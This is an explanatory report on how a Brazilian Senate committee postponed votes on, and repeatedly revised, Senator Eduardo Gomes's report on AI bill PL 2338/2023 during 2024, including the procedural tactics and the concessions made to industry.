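# Postponed votes and revised texts of Eduardo Gomes's AI bill report in 2024

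## What was Gomes's report, and how could a vote on it be put off?

Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338/2023, "the bill") is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee took it up, and Senator Eduardo Gomes, a committee member, rewrote it. From June to December 2024, the committee repeatedly postponed its vote on Gomes's report while he kept revising the text. The committee approved the report on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved the bill five days later.

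A Senate committee votes on a bill based on a report by one member, the rapporteur (*relator*), who recommends accepting or rejecting each amendment and proposes the text for the vote. If the changes are large, the rapporteur attaches a substitute (*substitutivo*), which replaces the entire original text. Gomes did this, so the senators who asked for more time in 2024 were mostly arguing about his substitute rather than the bill Pacheco had filed.

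### Where the bill came from

The Senate already had several AI bills before Pacheco's. The best known, PL 21/2020 by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had come from the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In 2022 Pacheco set up a commission of jurists under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to help draft a single text to replace the pending bills. Pacheco then filed their draft under his own name. The bill entered the Senate on 3 May 2023, according to its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

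In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA ("the committee" below), to examine the bills connected with the jurists' work. Its initial term was 120 days. On 16 August Pacheco's office grouped the bill with five others on the same subject and sent all six to the committee. Gomes became rapporteur a week later. Four more bills were added in February 2024, bringing the total to ten.

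Joined bills share one report, so Gomes's had to cover all ten. He explained his method when he read the report aloud on 18 June 2024, as transcribed in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He said that, apart from Pacheco's bill, five of the bills were mainly statements of principle that Pacheco's already covered. The remaining four dealt with particular problems, such as synthetic images of living or dead people and the use of AI in medicine and the courts. Gomes used Pacheco's bill as the base, added parts of the others, and recommended that the Senate declare the other nine moot.

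The committee had held hearings before any of this reached a vote, but senators disagreed about how many. Senator Fabiano Contarato counted ten, with more than 80 guests, while the committee's chair counted nine. Gomes, who included events outside the committee, spoke at one point of more than 140 hearings and seminars and at another of over 300. The Senado Federal record supports Contarato's count of ten, listing that many committee hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. Senator Marcos Pontes raised an objection that didn't depend on the total. He had chaired most of those hearings, and he pointed out that all of them had dealt with Pacheco's original text and that nobody had yet held a hearing on Gomes's.

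### The preliminary text of April 2024

Gomes first showed his own version on 24 April 2024. According to the meeting transcript, Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he called it a preliminary text, not a formal report of the kind the Senate's rules provide for. It recommended no vote, so the committee had nothing to decide on that day. Gomes asked for criticism and suggested a deadline of 8 or 9 May. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record 8 May as the deadline.

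This text already contained much of what senators later fought over. Gomes proposed a national system of AI regulation and governance, the SIA, in which existing regulators would keep authority over their own sectors. For example, the central bank would regulate AI in finance, and the telecommunications agency, Anatel, would regulate it in telecoms. A coordinating authority would cover the gaps between them. The government wanted the data protection authority, ANPD, in that role, and Gomes said he viewed the request favorably, provided ANPD was strengthened first.

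Gomes made several concessions to companies. He exempted systems still under research in a controlled setting, as well as free and open-source software, unless they were high-risk, meaning that the bill subjects their use to stricter duties such as an impact assessment. He also added a chapter on public support for innovation, lighter rules for small and medium-sized firms, and a role for self-regulation and certification.

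He also protected artists and journalists more than earlier drafts had, and added new duties for generative AI. He linked these duties to fake news, hate and violence, and to information integrity, the idea that AI should not damage the reliability of public information. This is hard to reconcile with the chair's statement to the committee in June that the report stayed well away from fake news. The June report was mostly about technical risk, but it still banned AI systems designed to violate information integrity, so senators who worried about speech had some basis for seeing a connection.

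Gomes was in no great hurry in April. He spoke of finishing the work by the end of the year, in time for Brazil to host the G20.

### The formal report

Gomes submitted his formal report on 7 June 2024, when he had six amendments to rule on. When he read a new version on 18 June, he ruled on 55, accepting 16 in full and 13 in part. Senators had filed most of the new ones in the preceding week, and according to the Senado Federal record, they filed 53 amendments on 18 June alone.

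The version he read kept the structure of Pacheco's bill, with rights for people affected by AI and duties that increase with a system's risk. Gomes said he had removed provisions so detailed that they might make the law rigid. He also redrafted nearly every entry in the list of high-risk uses so that no whole sector would fall under the stricter rules. The text now made ANPD the coordinator of the SIA. It left liability for damage caused by AI to the existing civil and consumer codes.

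Gomes called the report "partial" and told the committee that the previous 48 hours of negotiations had left him reading out some things he disagreed with. This was unusually candid for a rapporteur, and it meant that the person with the most control over the text was already saying it would change.

### From the reading to the vote

The formal sequence starts with the reading in committee. Before that, a vote depends on the rapporteur, who has to deliver a report, and the chair, who has to put it on the agenda and hold the meeting. Either can stop the process without a formal motion. Other members can only try to persuade them, as Senator Laércio Oliveira did on 18 June when he asked for new hearings before the reading.

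Once the rapporteur has read the report, any member may ask for a review (*vista*), which is time to study it before voting. If the chair grants a collective review, all members get that time together. Senator Weverton, of the Democratic Labour Party, and Contarato asked for a review on 18 June. Neither was trying to block the bill, and the government's leader, Jaques Wagner, had announced beforehand that senators would ask for a review.

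The senators disagreed about how long a review lasts. Wagner thought it lasted seven days and that the chair could extend it. The chair, granting the review under article 132 of the Senate's rules, said five days and added that members could ask only once. His ruling was the one that counted, though committees do sometimes agree on longer periods. Senators in another committee had agreed on a collective review of 15 days, according to Congresso em Foco's *Ao vivo* (2023), a live news report on a tax reform. None of these periods is long enough to explain a delay of almost six months.

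Members had other ways to gain time after the reading:

- **Hearings.** Article 93 of the standing rules, which Senado Federal (1970) adopted by resolution, lets a committee hold public hearings on a bill it is examining. A member proposes them and the committee decides. On 18 June it approved five more at Pontes's request, and nobody spoke against.
- **Amendments.** The chair said that the reading opened a new period for amendments, and that he hoped it would be the last. Senators were in fact still filing them on 3 December, when the number reached 198. Each one goes to the rapporteur for a ruling. A late amendment doesn't cancel a vote, but a few dozen of them give the rapporteur a good reason to ask for more time.
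- **Requests to postpone.** A member can formally ask the committee to put off the discussion or the vote. Senator Marcos Rogério filed one request of each kind in July.
- **Splitting the bundle.** A senator whose bill is joined to others can ask to have it separated. Senator Chico Rodrigues did so for two of the ten bills, and the whole file had to leave the committee on 25 June. It came back the next day, so the cost in time was trivial.

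At this stage, the rapporteur can file a supplementary opinion (*complementação de voto*) to revise a report he has already read without restarting the procedure. Gomes filed supplementary opinions on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. This made it easy for him to incorporate new demands, but it was awkward for his critics. If members can have only one review, and they used it in June, they have no right to another when the text is rewritten in November. They have to ask the chair or the rapporteur for time.

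I think the chair and Gomes, as rapporteur, held most of the power to delay a vote. A minority could slow the process, but hearings needed the committee's consent and the review was short. Postponing a vote for months required Gomes or the chair to agree, or at least to decide that forcing a vote was not worth the trouble.

The last step in committee is a vote, and if a majority approves the report, it becomes the committee's official opinion. On 18 June Senator Alessandro Vieira asked which other committees would then examine the bill, since colleagues with remaining doubts could raise them there. The chair replied, according to the Senado Federal transcript, that there were none, because a report from a special committee goes directly to the full Senate. Senators could still propose amendments on the floor, but they would have no second committee in which to negotiate the details. Pontes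 cited this as a reason for getting the text right first.

After the Senate passes the bill, it goes to the Chamber of Deputies, and if the Chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the Senate. Contarato and Weverton, who wanted a quick vote, both argued that the committee did not need a perfect text because there would be plenty of debate later. The committee was also temporary. The Senate had already extended it twice, and as of June it was due to end in August.

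### Who was on which side

Gomes, a senator for Tocantins, belonged to former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, the main opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and had been a government leader in Congress under Bolsonaro. Yet he was reporting on Pacheco's bill, which Lula's government supported and had helped to draft. At the April meeting, Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled relations with Congress, presented Gomes's background as an advantage, arguing that it showed AI was not an issue dividing government from opposition, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

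That was true of Gomes but much less so of his party. His most active critics on the committee's timetable and text sat for the Liberal Party as well:

- Marcos Pontes, a senator for São Paulo who uses the name Astronauta Marcos Pontes, was the committee's vice-chair. He had flown in space and had been Bolsonaro's science minister. In November 2023 he had filed a complete alternative text as the first amendment to the bill.
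- Marcos Rogério, of Rondônia, was the author of the July requests to postpone.
- Izalci Lucas, of the Federal District, had proposed among other things to delete the whole list of high-risk systems. Gomes rejected that amendment.

Laércio Oliveira of Sergipe, who was from a different party, the Progressistas, also wanted more time. He had filed nearly 30 amendments by his own count. He said he was about to report on another bill that had been in Congress for 12 years, and that this one was a baby by comparison.

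Lula's Workers' Party, by contrast, wanted the bill to advance. Wagner asked for a vote before the July recess, partly because he feared that a much weaker bill would otherwise prevail. Contarato, of Espírito Santo, argued that the committee had debated enough. Their party colleague Rogério Carvalho, of Sergipe (not to be confused with Marcos Rogério), filed amendments, including one, which Gomes accepted, to shift the burden of proof in favour of weaker parties in AI disputes.

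The chair, Carlos Viana of Podemos, represented Minas Gerais and was also running for mayor of Belo Horizonte in 2024. In June he complained that the committee had been trying for three weeks to get the report delivered, and he promised a vote before the recess.

Even so, Marcos Rogério praised Gomes at the June meeting as a rapporteur who had not fallen in love with his own report, and Pontes thanked him for trying to fit so many proposals into it. But Gomes found it odd that outside organisations which had taken part in the earlier hearings were now asking for extensions. He told any company or association that wanted a change to submit a written proposal under its own name, and said that if some of them wanted no regulation at all, they should admit it.

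## Why was there no vote between June and November?

In June, senators were still arguing about whether Gomes should read the text of his report. In July, Viana called off a vote he had scheduled himself, and Gomes backed the decision. The municipal elections then interrupted the committee's work, and it met only once between 9 July and 28 November, for a hearing. The committee never voted to reject or postpone the report.

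The Senado Federal log of the bill and the committee's transcripts give this sequence for 2024:

| Date | Text | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Report filed on 7 June | Reading | The committee cancelled the meeting that morning |
| 18 June | New version of the report | Reading | Gomes read it; Viana granted a collective review; the committee approved five more hearings |
| 1–3 July | Same report | Three hearings | The committee held all three |
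| 4 July | First supplementary opinion | Reading | Gomes read it; Viana set the vote for 9 July |
| 9 July | Same text | Vote | Viana cancelled the vote and set no new date |
| 4 September | Same text | Hearing | The committee held it |
| 28 November | Second supplementary opinion | Reading | Gomes read it; Viana set the vote for 3 December |

### The attempts to read the report in June

The federal prosecutors' association reported in its weekly bulletin on Congress, ANPR's *Resultado 10 a 14 de junho de 2024* (2024), that some people expected a vote as early as 12 June. This was optimistic, because Gomes had not yet read out his report. On 11 June the full Senate held a debate on the bill at the request of Gomes and other senators, according to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024). Senators filed 21 amendments the same day.

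The committee cancelled the meeting at 9:55 the next morning, four hours before the start. The notice on the agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), consists only of the words "meeting cancelled". The new amendments probably contributed to the cancellation. On 18 June, Viana complained of three weeks of failed attempts to deliver the report. He must have been including attempts that never reached an agenda, because the log shows one cancelled meeting and Gomes had filed the report only 11 days earlier.

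Viana opened the 18 June meeting by warning that senators would be doing the country a disservice if they kept filing requests in order to "postpone, postpone, postpone", according to the Senado Federal transcript. He was especially suspicious of late amendments. Participants in the hearings had already proposed 40, and he asked what could justify another 40 or 50 after a year of discussion. Marcos Rogério replied that any senator was free to file them.

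Pontes wanted a last round of hearings on Gomes's new text, and he thought the committee could still vote by 17 July. But he didn't accept that Brazil was in a race. He thought Brazil could learn from other countries' AI laws, copying what worked and avoiding what didn't, just as he used to let a bus overtake him on the BR-101 highway at night in fog and then follow it because the driver knew the road. Laércio Oliveira wanted the hearings before the reading, to give Gomes time to study the amendments.

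Wagner and Contarato wanted Gomes to read the report that day, and he did. In exchange, Pontes got the five hearings he wanted. The deal started the formal procedure without requiring a vote on a text that was still being revised.

Gomes, who disagreed with parts of what he was about to read, also wanted time. He told the committee that he had asked Viana and the party leaders for it, on the understanding that the process would move forward a little in the meantime. He complained that the objections had arrived late, saying that a 400-metre hurdles race can't have all its hurdles in the last ten metres. He also suspected that some of the late "contributions", a word he put in quotation marks, were meant to disrupt the report.

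### Three hearings and a new text

At a conference in Lisbon at the end of June, Gomes said that the Senate would discuss the text starting the following week, according to Correio Braziliense's *Desafios que envolvem a IA* (2024). The committee then held hearings on three consecutive days. The first covered risk classification and the third covered the governance of AI systems. Speakers on the third day included a manager from Google, a director of the banks' federation and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat.

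These hearings gave Pontes his public discussion of the new text, but they could not have changed much. The third began at 2 p.m. on 3 July, and senators filed 26 more amendments that day. The committee met at 11 the next morning to hear Gomes read his supplementary opinion, so he had less than a day to use what the last speakers said. Of the 73 new amendments he had to rule on, he accepted five in full and seven in part.

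Viana announced on 4 July that the committee would vote on 9 July, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024). He hoped that the full Senate would vote in the week of 15 July, as Pacheco had asked. Gomes was willing to take more time if the senators needed it, but he said they had to settle the points on which they already agreed, or the talks would amount to stalling or a boycott. He also objected to people who won a point in negotiation and immediately took the same demand elsewhere.

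Pontes thought the process was going well but wanted more time for the ideas to settle. He compared it to landing an aircraft, when a pilot can't rush the final procedures. Esperidião Amin, a Progressistas senator from Santa Catarina who did not sit on the committee, had come because he feared the bill would regulate matters that belonged in other laws. Gomes's opening remarks reassured him, but he said that, like Saint Thomas, he would believe it when he saw the text.

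### The quorum objection of 9 July

Senators filed another 12 amendments on 8 and 9 July. When the committee met on 9 July, Marcos Rogério raised a point of order before it could approve the minutes of the previous meeting. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), he argued that the collective review Viana had granted on 4 July was void because only six members had registered that day, too few for a quorum. He said that article 109 of the Senate's rules allows a committee to decide only when a majority of its members is present, and that granting a review is part of deciding. The committee would therefore have to wait for a meeting with a quorum before granting one.

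If Viana had accepted this, a vote that morning would have been hard to defend. He rejected it, saying that he had granted the review at the 18th meeting and had only made a comment at the 20th, on 4 July. When Marcos Rogério pressed him, Viana said that on 4 July he had given the senators more time, but not a review. Marcos Rogério said that his own objection had had the opposite effect to the one he intended.

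Neither part of Viana's answer matches the record. In the Senado Federal transcript of 4 July, he says that "the collective review is granted", as agreed with all the members. The official result of that meeting, also from Senado Federal, records only that Gomes read his supplementary opinion. The 18th meeting was one of the July hearings, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 18ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). Viana had granted the review at the 16th meeting, on 18 June, and may have confused the date with the meeting number.

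His conclusion was still the safer one under the rules. If the June review was the only one, the committee had used its one allowed review, and attendance on 4 July no longer mattered.

The speakers didn't agree on the number of hearings either. Viana now counted 12 and said that the committee had held all five that Pontes had requested. Gomes said 12 and moments later 14. The log lists 13, ten in 2023 and three in July.

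### Why Viana and Gomes chose to wait

The objection failed, but there was no vote. Viana told the committee that he had already decided against holding one after a long talk with Gomes that morning. The official result, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 21ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), records the outcome as "postponed".

Viana's main reason for the delay was that a very contentious bill would pass neither the full Senate nor the Chamber. He also wanted every senator to understand the text before voting. If 1% or 2% of it was in doubt, he would rather remove that part than endanger the rest. He blamed much of the trouble on people spreading the accusation of censorship on social media for money and attention. He added that there had never been any hurry, and that he and Gomes had agreed on this from the start. This is difficult to reconcile with his statements on 18 June, when he promised a vote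 before the recess and said he would be firm about deadlines.

The critics welcomed the decision. Izalci Lucas, who argued that the text would hold back innovation, wanted to wait at least until after the recess. He pointed out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had discussed AI for years. Pontes agreed that most senators didn't know the subject, but warned that the discussion could not go on forever. Rogério Carvalho, from the Workers' Party, said that the Senate needed to bring the matter to a close, but he did not ask Viana to reverse the decision.

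Gomes said that "nobody here is in a hurry to get it wrong" ("Ninguém aqui tem pressa para errar"), and he also made a more tactical case for waiting. If the committee approved the text that day or the next morning, he said, it would sit through the recess and then go to the Chamber, where Senate bills were piling up. He cited a bill on video-on-demand services that the Senate had passed unanimously and that was now stalled. He said there were about ten such cases, and that sending another bill was useless without at least a minimal agreement on how the Chamber would handle it.

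He also denied that either side was short of votes. He said the opposition could have pushed the text through at one point and the government could have done so soon afterwards, but he had wanted neither to happen.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A bill achieves little if the Chamber ignores it, but delay would help only if the two houses used the extra time to reach an agreement. Gomes spoke of efforts to repair their working relationship, but he named no agreement on this bill.

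He was also giving more time to people whose conduct annoyed him. He complained that an organisation could raise ten points, get nine of them, and then publish a statement attacking all of the committee's work because of the tenth. Viana had made the same complaint a few minutes earlier, in answer to Izalci Lucas, who had cited a paper by the CNI, the national confederation of industry. Viana insisted that every sector had been at the hearings and that he was extending the deadline out of respect for the senators. Izalci replied that the committee had listened to the sectors without giving them what they asked for.

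In a November 2024 opinion article for Brasil de Fato, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who campaign for communication rights, blamed the failure to vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and on resistance from the right and far right. The transcripts partly support them. Izalci had the CNI's paper with him when he asked for more time, and the senators who pushed hardest for delay belonged to the Liberal Party. But lobbying could not postpone a vote without the chair's help. Viana and Gomes both thought waiting would produce a stronger bill, and on 9 July no senator from the government's side tried to stop them.

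Pacheco was the only person who might have hurried the committee. He said that morning that the Senate should vote before the recess, which began on 18 July, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). But Gomes told the committee that Pacheco had never telephoned to hurry him or interfered in its work. If both accounts are true, Pacheco wanted a quick vote but left the timetable to Viana.

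### The election and the long gap

Viana told reporters the same day that he thought a vote before the October municipal elections was very unlikely. Congresso em Foco reported that he expected senators to be in their home states from the recess onwards, following the campaigns, and that he thought the bill needed more of them in Brasília. Gomes didn't want to rule out an earlier date. He said that with an open deadline, they could meet later that day, reach an agreement and vote.

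Viana was campaigning in Belo Horizonte and was away for what he later described as almost five months of leave and absence. His leave can't be the whole explanation, since the committee still had Pontes as vice-chair. But Pontes wanted more changes, so he had little reason to force a vote on the July text.

The committee's 22nd meeting, on 4 September, was a hearing on self-regulation and good practice, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The speakers included a lawyer from the CNI, a representative of a technology industry council in Washington and Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, a technology policy institute. It was the fourth of the five hearings that Pontes had requested, and there is no record of the fifth in the log.

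Apart from that hearing, the bill's log for these months is nearly empty. Mecias de Jesus filed four amendments on 11 July, and the next three came on 4 and 5 November. The negotiations took place outside this record, and Valente and Martins wrote that senators and ministries were still bargaining over the text in the last week of November. By their account, the economic and industry ministries had joined the talks, and the government, which had quietly supported the bill, was now pressing for looser rules. Valente and Martins strongly oppose those changes, but their article helps explain why Gomes had a new text ready when the committee finally met.

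The committee remained in place only because the Senate kept extending its term. In June, Contarato had counted two extensions. By 28 November Gomes counted five, so the Senate had granted three more if both men counted the same way. Gomes presented the extensions as proof of openness, on the grounds that every sector had asked for more time.

### The reading of 28 November

The committee met for 39 minutes on 28 November, while many senators were still in a meeting of party leaders. Gomes had just come from that meeting, after talking to Pacheco and the leaders about the reading. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), he counts 470 days of work, one preliminary text, four reports, 149 amendments and more than 2,000 pages of contributions.

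The notes to that day's agenda mention the report that went to collective review in June and two supplementary opinions, dated 4 July and 27 November, rather than four reports. The difference is mostly due to what counts as a report. Gomes filed one version on 7 June and another on 18 June, and counting both along with the two supplementary opinions gives four. The log has two entries for the November opinion because he changed it while presenting it. The version he read out partly accepted several more amendments, including some on training for workers.

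Rogério Carvalho was the only other senator who spoke, and he praised the text. None of the senators who had asked for more time in July spoke. Marcos Rogério had filed two requests for postponement more than four months earlier, and Viana declared them moot.

Viana then reminded the senators' staff that members could not ask for another review. Members could file amendments until Monday, 2 December. Viana set the vote for Tuesday, 3 December, provisionally at 11 a.m., after a vote on the annual budget. Gomes agreed and hoped the full Senate could vote on the bill the same week.

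## What did critics want changed to protect innovation, and what did Marcos Pontes propose?

In the text he read on 28 November, Gomes granted companies several concessions he had refused in July. Senators who had asked for more time had proposed most of them. Marcos Pontes also wanted a different kind of law, based on principles, which he had set out in his alternative text of November 2023.

### Pontes's draft

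Gomes (2024) summarises Pontes's draft, Amendment 1 to the bill, in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The draft has 22 articles, compared with 45 in Pacheco's bill. Gomes's text had grown to at least 72 by July.

Under the draft, the federal government would pay for training, research and development in AI. It would also create an advanced cybersecurity programme, set national targets for AI and cybersecurity, and choose the authority in charge of AI. A new National Council on Artificial Intelligence would guide and supervise the development and use of the technology.

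Pontes spoke of a law of principles, but his draft also contains binding rules. One chapter covers liability for damage, and another sets duties for developers and operators according to a system's level of risk. The risk level depends on the probability of harm and the system's negative impact. Gomes's summary mentions no list of high-risk uses.

Pontes told the committee on 18 June that the draft came from the hearings he chaired. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he had started from Pacheco's bill, removed what was too restrictive and added what might help, including a way to deal with obsolescence.

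Pontes filed more than a dozen further amendments to Gomes's text rather than putting the draft forward as a rival report. A committee member who disagrees with the rapporteur can file a separate opinion (*voto em separado*), but the Senado Federal log lists none from Pontes between early July and the vote in December.

### The case for a law of principles

Pontes wanted a law that left companies free to develop and use AI in Brazil and reduced the risks to citizens. He saw that freedom as a matter of jobs and tax revenue. He said technology companies can move easily, and asked the committee where AI companies were likely to go if Europe restricted commercial uses and the United States allowed them.

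Pontes objected mainly to writing risk categories into the statute. He argued that a use that is high-risk today may be medium or low risk tomorrow, or the other way round, and that Congress can't amend the law every time that happens. He wanted a "living" law, under which sector regulators would periodically review the risks with researchers, companies and civil society.

Pontes made his fullest case on 9 July, as recorded in Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He suggested checking the text for provisions that might no longer be true in ten years and treating each one as a warning. He also wanted objective criteria for risk, because subjective ones create legal uncertainty. He thought the law should guide existing sector rules without interfering with them.

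Pontes blamed the text's faults partly on the complexity of the subject but mostly on fear. He thought fear had led people to describe high-risk uses in the statute, leave the classification of risk to someone's judgement, and add matters that belonged in other laws, such as copyright and fake news. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records him making a similar point five days earlier, when he quoted a remark he had heard in the United States that restricting AI is much riskier than using it, because people can only reduce risks they know.

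Pontes wanted the law to last and to provide certainty, but these aims conflict. A list in the statute may go out of date, but it lets companies know in advance which rules apply to them. If regulators write the list, the law will last longer, but companies will depend more on the regulators' judgement. Pontes's draft tried to solve this by measuring risk through probability and impact, but someone would still have to estimate both.

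Pontes argued that Brazil was not in a race because banks and health providers already followed compliance rules stricter than the legislation. He also incorrectly said that Europe had passed its law and then had to withdraw it after heavy criticism. The European Union had given its AI Act final approval in May 2024.

Rogério Carvalho thought speed did matter. He told Pontes that Brazil had already missed many chances to make a technological leap, and that whoever moved first could make up for lost time. Gomes wanted a law soon for a different reason. He said on 4 July that the existing situation was the worst regulation of all, because a few people were giving orders to everyone else.

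### What Gomes took from Pontes

The first version of Gomes's June report accepted only the principles from Pontes's draft. On 18 June, Gomes said he had used almost all of the draft's concepts, foundations and principles, along with its idea of a chapter on promoting AI and another on the state's duty to encourage training and education.

Pontes had proposed a national council representing several sectors and an interdisciplinary advisory group. Gomes also adapted these bodies, putting a multisector chamber and a committee of experts and scientists inside the SIA.

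Gomes didn't list what he left out, but comparing the texts shows most of it. He kept Pacheco's structure for the rules companies would have to follow, and he named ANPD as coordinator, whereas Pontes would have let the government choose. He was also more cautious about public money. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed, as Pontes had, that the federal government fund AI training and research, but Gomes reduced the idea to a guideline on encouraging training.

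Pontes got much of the regular review he wanted. In the first June version, Gomes let the SIA identify new high-risk uses and let sector regulators decide which uses in their own markets were high-risk. They would first have to allow public participation and analyse the regulatory impact.

Gomes defended this power against the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, whose Amendment 2 would have stopped the authority from updating the list. Gomes rejected the amendment, saying that new applications appear too quickly for the legislative process to keep up. He also rejected an amendment that defined regulated systems by their computing power, arguing that a law tied to a technical specification would become obsolete. Gomes and Pontes therefore agreed that the categories would have to change but disagreed about whether the statute should contain an initial list.

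### Izalci Lucas and the industry confederation

Izalci Lucas, who chaired a group of members of Congress who support science and innovation, told the committee on 9 July that the problem with the bill began in article 1 because it regulated the technology itself instead of its uses. He contrasted this with the approach of the United Kingdom, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe. He said that AI was a tool and that sectors such as health already had ways to punish its abuse.

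He was especially worried about startups. He expected that young people with technical skills would do the same work online from other countries, and that Brazil would lose the innovation. When Viana said the law would probably need revising in two years, Izalci replied that it would need revising the following week.

Izalci had a point about article 1, which in the first June version covered the conception and development of AI systems as well as their use. Gomes refused to narrow it on 4 July. But the strictest duties depended on use, because the high-risk list named purposes such as screening job applicants, deciding university admissions and keeping electricity networks safe. Europe was also a poor example for Izalci's argument, because its AI Act puts duties on developers too. He did not name a product or company that the bill would stop.

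Izalci based much of this on the CNI's paper and said that other groups, including the technology association Brasscom, had the same concerns. Viana's claim that nine of the CNI's ten points had been met is hard to check. He didn't list the points or say which one was missing, and neither did Gomes, who named no organisation.

Nine out of ten is a surprisingly high score, given that Gomes's rulings of 4 July had just refused most of the amendments on the law's scope, risk classification and impact assessment. If the CNI's list overlapped much with those amendments, more than one point was still open.

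Gomes sympathised with the CNI on industrial policy. On 4 July he mentioned its concern for development and said Brazil was turning its factories into assembly plants for foreign parts because it had no policy to promote its own industry.

### How the duties on companies changed

Gomes's first changes, on 18 June, were fairly small. He exempted suppliers that only distribute a system from the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. He also limited external audits to systems that were high-risk or had significant legal effects. But he made one duty stricter by requiring public participation in the impact assessment as a rule, rather than only "whenever possible".

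On 4 July Gomes revised the opening of the high-risk article to require regulators to consider the probability and severity of harm when classifying risk, a test close to the one in Pontes's draft. He was responding to amendments by Izalci, Carlos Portinho and Vanderlan Cardoso. He also accepted part of an amendment by Laércio Oliveira, so that only significant damage would count towards a high-risk classification, and added the protection of trade secrets to the law's foundations.

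He also changed his mind about credit scoring. On 18 June he had said that systems that assess a person's capacity to take on debt must stay in the high-risk category because they undeniably had serious consequences for people. On 4 July he listed their removal from that category among adjustments to the text, and gave no reason for the reversal.

The larger concessions came on 28 November, as transcribed in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The table compares them with the first June version and Gomes's July rulings.

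| Rule | First June version | 4 July | 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, non-economic use | Exempt, except from the rules on general-purpose and generative AI | Gomes refused to change the exemptions | Exempt |
| Research and testing | Exempt if the only purpose was research and scientific development | Gomes refused to change the exemptions | Exempt until the system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real conditions |
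| "Large scale" as a criterion for high risk | Included | Gomes refused to remove it | Removed |
| Governance officer for high-risk systems | Mandatory | Gomes refused to remove the post | Removed |
| Simplified rules | For open standards and national development | No change announced | For public-interest projects and priorities of science, technology and innovation policy |
| Preliminary assessment | Mandatory | No change announced | Voluntary |

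Gomes presented the wider exemptions as one of the most notable changes in the text. He exaggerated the change for private use, most of which the June version had already exempted, but the research exemption did change. In June, a company testing a commercial product could not be sure its purpose counted as purely scientific. By November, the exemption depended on whether the product had been launched, which is much easier for a startup to establish.

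Izalci had filed Amendment 104 to remove the "large scale" criterion. Gomes rejected the amendment in July but accepted it in November, explaining that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy burden. His explanation doesn't match the June wording, which measured scale by the number of people affected, the geographical reach, and the duration and frequency of use. A small firm could train a system on a lot of data and still have few users.

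His account of the new classification was also unclear. Earlier in the same speech he said it would no longer depend "only" on the scale of use, which suggests that scale was still a factor.

The bill would have required each company with a high-risk system to appoint a governance officer (*encarregado*), either a person or a committee, to deal with the public and the authorities and oversee the company's use of AI. Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira proposed removing the post. Gomes agreed in November, saying that companies should be free to organise their own governance. Companies kept their other governance duties, so the change mainly spared them the appointment.

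### The preliminary assessment

In the preliminary assessment, a developer or user of an AI system works out the system's level of risk. Gomes kept this check from Pacheco's bill. Under Article 12 of the first June version, developers and the organisations using their systems "deverão realizar avaliação preliminar" ("must carry out a preliminary assessment") before a system went on the market or into use. They had to keep records of it for five years, whatever the level of risk. The authority could later reclassify a system, and sector regulators could simplify or waive the check.

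For example, a company that sold software for screening job applicants would have had to do a preliminary assessment of it before launch. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, so the company would then have had to do a full impact assessment. The maker of a spelling checker, which Gomes considered a trivial use of AI, would also have had to do the preliminary assessment unless its regulator had waived it.

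Gomes announced no change to this duty on 18 June or 4 July. He changed it by accepting part of an amendment that Senator Mara Gabrilli filed on 4 November. On 28 November he described the preliminary assessment as "uma boa prática, portanto, não mais obrigatória" ("a good practice, therefore no longer mandatory"). The law would offer incentives for doing it voluntarily. He argued that this would encourage companies to manage their risks actively instead of just complying with a rule.

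The company with the spelling checker clearly benefits from this. The effect on the recruitment company is harder to judge. Gomes did not say he had dropped the impact assessment, and recruitment software could still count as high-risk. But in the June version, a company had to do an impact assessment if its preliminary assessment showed a high risk. If it can now skip the preliminary assessment, it may have no finding to act on and no record to show a regulator. The list in the statute then matters more, because the company may have no other way to know that it has stricter duties.

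### What Gomes refused

Gomes kept that list throughout. On 18 June he did not read out a reason for rejecting Amendment 40, which would have deleted the list. He may have thought deletion unnecessary, since he had already narrowed the entries and regulators could adjust them later.

He also rejected an amendment that would have limited the whole law to high-risk systems. On 28 November, he said that the text focused on high-risk AI but also needed a minimum set of rights and general duties for all systems. The critics, by contrast, wanted most AI to stay outside the law.

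Gomes refused several other demands that would have reduced companies' legal exposure. Two amendments would have stopped the authorities from adding penalties under the AI law to penalties for the same conduct under the data protection law or the consumer code. He rejected both without giving a reason. Viana and Pontes each tried to remove or limit the right to bring complaints to the authorities and the courts, and Gomes answered that the constitution guaranteed that right.

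Pontes, Laércio Oliveira and Marcos Rogério also wanted to change the rules on the impact assessment, including those on public participation, publication and outside consultants. Gomes rejected these changes on 4 July. He said risk-based regulation needed some public scrutiny if it was also to protect rights, and that companies could still leave trade secrets out of what they published.

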